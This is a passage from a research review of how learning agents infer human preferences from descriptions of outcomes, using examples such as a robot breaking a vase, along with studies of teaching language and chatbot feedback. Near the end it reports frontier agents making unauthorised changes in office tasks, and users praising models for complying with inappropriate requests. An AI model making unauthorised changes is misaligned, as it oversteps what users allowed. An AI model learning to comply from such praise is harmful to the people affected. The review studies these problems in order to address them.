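To treat a partner's choice of sentence as evidence, the agent needs a model of how the partner chooses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat human feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people are more likely to pick options that lead to higher reward. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping it to letting it do what it was about to do. When the feedback is speech, the options are the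 sentences the person could have said.

Here is how the model applies to outcome descriptions. Let $w$ stand for what the partner values, and let $U(u, w)$ be the usefulness of the sentence $u$, meaning what the partner would gain if the agent brought about the described outcome again. The partner says $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid w) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, U(u, w)\}}{\sum_{u'} \exp\{\beta\, U(u', w)\}}$$

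where the sum covers every sentence that is true of the outcome. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the partner picks the more useful sentence. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's new belief about what the partner values:

$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Suppose the gripper ends an episode in the bottom left corner, holding the red cat, and the partner says one sentence about it. The partner might value having the cat grasped (worth 1, with the corner worth 0) or having the gripper in the corner (the reverse), and the agent considers these equally likely. If $\beta$ is 2, a partner who values the cat says "you grasped the red cat" with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, while a partner who values the corner says it 12% of the time. After hearing the sentence, the agent is 88% sure that the partner values the cat.

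If the partner picks a true sentence at random, both probabilities are 50%, and the agent's belief doesn't change. An exhaustive partner doesn't change the belief either, because it says both sentences whatever it values. A description is evidence of the partner's preferences only if those preferences affect what the partner says.

### When people remark on mishaps

Now suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and breaks a vase on the way, and the partner says "you broke the vase". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the cup is worth 0 to the partner and that a broken vase is worth 1, 0 or −1. The agent starts out 90% sure that the partner minds broken vases. It uses the same speaker model as before:

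| Partner's attitude to a broken vase | Chance of the remark | Belief before | After one remark | After three remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 88% | 1% | 5% | 35% |
| Is indifferent | 50% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| Minds it | 12% | 90% | 67% | 8% |

After the partner complains about each of three broken vases, the agent is 92% sure that the partner doesn't mind broken vases. The agent calculates this correctly from its speaker model, but the model is wrong because people remark on bad outcomes as well as good ones.

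A more realistic partner might choose sentences by how strongly they like or mind the outcome. The chance of the remark is then 88% whether the partner likes broken vases or minds them. The agent's belief that the partner minds rises from 90% to 94% after one remark and 97% after three, but minding stays 90 times as likely as liking. The agent learns from the remarks that broken vases matter to the partner, but it needs other evidence to learn whether breaking them is good or bad.

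IMAGINE's agent can learn what its partner wants only from the descriptions. A pretrained language model could be used to predict that people dislike broken vases, which would help in most homes. It would help less when a person's wishes are unusual, or when the same words can report either success or damage, as "You knocked down the wall" does on a demolition site and in a home.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot has the wrong model of a person. Milli and Dragan proved that when the robot and the person share the same payoff, interpreting the person's behaviour literally is more robust to such errors than assuming the person is trying to teach. By analogy, an agent that doesn't know why its partner spoke should treat "you broke the vase" as a fact rather than a hint. IMAGINE's agent instead adopts every described outcome as something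 to practise.

### What people say when they are trying to teach

In three experiments, researchers tested how well a program can infer preferences from people's words. The people always knew the reward and were trying to convey it, which makes the inference easier than it would be from casual remarks.

The game in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* gave a learner eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and afterwards the teacher sent the learner messages. The programs that took the learner's place divided each message into a sentiment $\zeta$ and a list $f$ of the features it was about, then looked for feature values $w$ that fit

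$$\zeta \approx f \cdot w$$

"Yellow is bad" lowers the value of yellow. "Good job" raises the value of every feature of the objects the learner has just collected.

A literal program used only the sentiment that the teacher expressed. A pragmatic program also assumed that a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", meant approval, and it marked down any feature the teacher hadn't mentioned. In live games, the pragmatic program scored 43% of the maximum and the literal one 35%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, reached 44%. When the programs learned only from messages about features, the pragmatic one scored 58% and the literal one 41%.

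Treating a mention as approval therefore probably helped in this game, although the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the other assumption. Treating mentions this way makes sense here because the teachers were suggesting what to collect next, whereas someone who reports an accident isn't suggesting anything. A neural network trained on the teachers' messages in the same experiment misinterpreted negative statements about features because teachers seldom made them.

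People also give away preferences when they ask for something. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, recruited pairs of crowd workers for 813 flight-booking games. One player had a hidden set of preferences about eight features, such as airline and price, and told the other which of three flights to book. Their speaker model combines two reasons for choosing a sentence:

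$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid w) + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

The first term is the chance of saying $u$ to pick out the best flight on offer, and the second is the chance of saying it to express a general preference. The model weighted both equally and chose the right flight from three new ones 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model with only the first term and 57.8% for one with only the second. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a model that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly was right 60.2% of the time. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

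Speakers tended to mention the features with the most extreme values, which supports the idea that people talk about what matters to them, whether they want it or want to avoid it. Phrases like "anything but american" made clear which they meant, but a description of an outcome usually has no such phrase.

Lin and colleagues also point out that someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may just be identifying the flight. "You put the red cup on the shelf" has the same ambiguity, since the colour may matter to the partner or may only distinguish one cup from another.

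The third experiment, by Sumers and colleagues, let people state values instead of describing outcomes. The 99 participants played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. They chose either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a statement of what a feature was worth from a menu. They mostly chose instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and statements of worth when the tourist would go on to unknown patches.

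Sumers and colleagues then built a listener that inferred from each of the 2,772 messages both what the guide valued and how far ahead the guide was planning. Its later choices earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the messages literally. Listeners that assumed a fixed planning distance earned 0.83 and 0.91.

A guide who cared only about the tourist's reward would sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants regularly chose the true statement instead. This is encouraging for the accuracy of outcome descriptions, but it also means that people say some things mainly because they are true. An agent that assumes people chose every statement for its usefulness will read too much into those statements.

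### What people say to chatbots

The best recent evidence about unprompted remarks comes from conversations with language models, where the user's next message often comments on the answer. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. If people talk to robots the same way, an agent that takes every remark as approval will often be wrong. But the comparison is loose, because these users were reacting to answers they had asked for.

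Complaints can still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues treated the answers that users complained about as examples to avoid, and had the model generate better ones. This raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval2, a standard test of answer quality, from 37% to between 45% and 49%. A method that trained the model to copy the answers users liked lowered the model's win rate to 19% after two rounds. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed set of liked answers became stale, so the result doesn't prove that complaints contain more information than praise.

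Praise can also be a poor guide to what an agent should do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. The praise may have sincerely reflected what those users wanted, but a developer would not want the model to learn from it. A robot that learns perfectly what one partner wants could also learn behavior its developer would not want.

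Many dissatisfied people don't complain clearly. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used models to try to detect dissatisfaction from users' messages alone and checked the results against the users' own reports. On a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%, the models scored at most 15 points above guessing.

A language model can often interpret a complaint without being told that it is one. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." The model then reassesses each word of its answer in light of the user's message, and training reinforces the words that have become more likely and discourages those that have become less likely. "You broke the vase" might work in the same way if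 the model would plan a different route after reading it, though the judgement would come from the model's general knowledge of people and not from the sentence.

### Adding a judgement to the description

The simplest remedy is for the partner to say whether the outcome was good. "Good job" alone applies to everything the robot has just done, including breaking the vase. Adding descriptions lets the partner judge each outcome separately, as in "Good, you put the cup on the shelf, but it's bad that you broke the vase." Teachers in the shape-collecting game gave praise or criticism in most episodes without being told to, so this probably wouldn't take much extra effort.

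The agent would still have to interpret the praise carefully. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. A partner may therefore praise a beginner for grasping a cup and say nothing when an experienced robot does the same. The agent shouldn't take that silence to mean that the partner no longer cares about the cup.

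Another option is to separate the goals the agent understands from those it may pursue. It could learn what "break vase" means from descriptions and then pursue only the goals that someone gives it. ACTRCE's agent learned from descriptions of stepping on lava, but its program never told it to step on lava. But an agent that waits for instructions can't choose what to practice.

As a compromise, a person could go through the agent's list and remove the bad goals. At five seconds per goal, reviewing IMAGINE's 192 goals would take 16 minutes, while reviewing the 9,000 or so that LMA3 collected would take more than 12 hours. But an approved goal won't necessarily suit every situation. "Grasp any animal" might be fine for toys but not for a live cat.

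Comparisons can also reveal trade-offs. Someone could watch one attempt in which the cup reaches the shelf and the vase breaks, and another in which neither moves, then say which was better. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities:

$$P(w \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid w)$$

where each $c_i$ is one piece of feedback. This assumes that the pieces are independent once $w$ is fixed.

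Suppose an agent doesn't know whether its partner likes broken vases, minds them or is indifferent. The agent assumes that the partner remarks on what matters most to the partner, so after "you broke the vase" it puts the probability that the partner minds at 39%. The partner then compares two attempts that differ only in whether the vase broke, and prefers the one where it didn't. With the same $\beta$ for both kinds of feedback, that probability rises to 69%. The comparison alone would have given 59%, so the remark helps even though it doesn't show which outcome the partner prefers.

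Several recent methods combine language with comparisons, which fits the view of Hwang and colleagues that language alone is too ambiguous to capture exactly what someone intends. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two attempts and judge them on several criteria, which they can name in their own words. A single reward model takes the criterion's name as input. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a stated reason alongside the comparison.

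Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching covers some features better than others. The paper's robot asks for comparisons about the features it is still unsure of and explains what to look for. In simulation, choosing questions this way did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned.

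### Side effects that nobody mentions

These remedies mostly depend on someone naming an outcome or noticing a difference between two attempts, so they can miss damage that nobody comments on. IMAGINE's classifier needs only one object to meet the goal. If the goal is "grasp red cat" and the gripper holds the cat, the agent gets the reward even if it has broken a vase.

Agents that use office software often cause this kind of harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks and found that they made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. A success classifier would give full reward to these harmful but successful runs. Ambiguous tasks carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained traps. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) notes that most evaluations assume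 fully specified success criteria, while real tasks often depend on requirements that users never state.

Descriptions of mishaps could be useful here. Once a partner has said "you broke the vase" often enough, the classifier can recognise a broken vase. If someone then marks that outcome as bad, the designer can subtract it from the reward for every other goal:

$$r(s, g) = R(s, g) - \lambda \sum_{h \in B} R(s, h)$$

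where $R$ is the success classifier, $B$ is the set of outcomes marked as bad, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent would then use its knowledge of "break vase" to avoid breaking vases. This requires the mishap to happen several times first, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a home. A false positive would also punish the agent for something harmless.

When nobody has described an outcome, the agent has only that omission as evidence of what the partner wants. Nobody may have mentioned a white carpet because nobody cares about it, because the robot has never walked on it, or because everyone assumes the robot should keep off. The pragmatic program in the shape-collecting game discounted whatever teachers didn't mention, on the assumption that they mention what matters. This works for coloured shapes, but in a home it could lead a robot to ignore the carpet.

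The state of a room is sometimes evidence of what people want. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier research in which a robot can reach its destination by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should too. This inference works only where people have lived for a while and had some reason to cross the carpet, so the robot couldn't use it to learn to protect a vase that arrived that morning.

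*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) summarises two other approaches that don't need language. One penalises an agent for making states unreachable, and the other learns from the order of events which actions can be undone, so the agent can avoid the rest. Both would discourage breaking a vase, but they could also discourage growing a tree that can't shrink back, because neither distinguishes permanent changes that people want from those they don't. A designer could exempt whatever the instruction names, so that growing the requested tree would carry no penalty but breaking the vase beside it still would.
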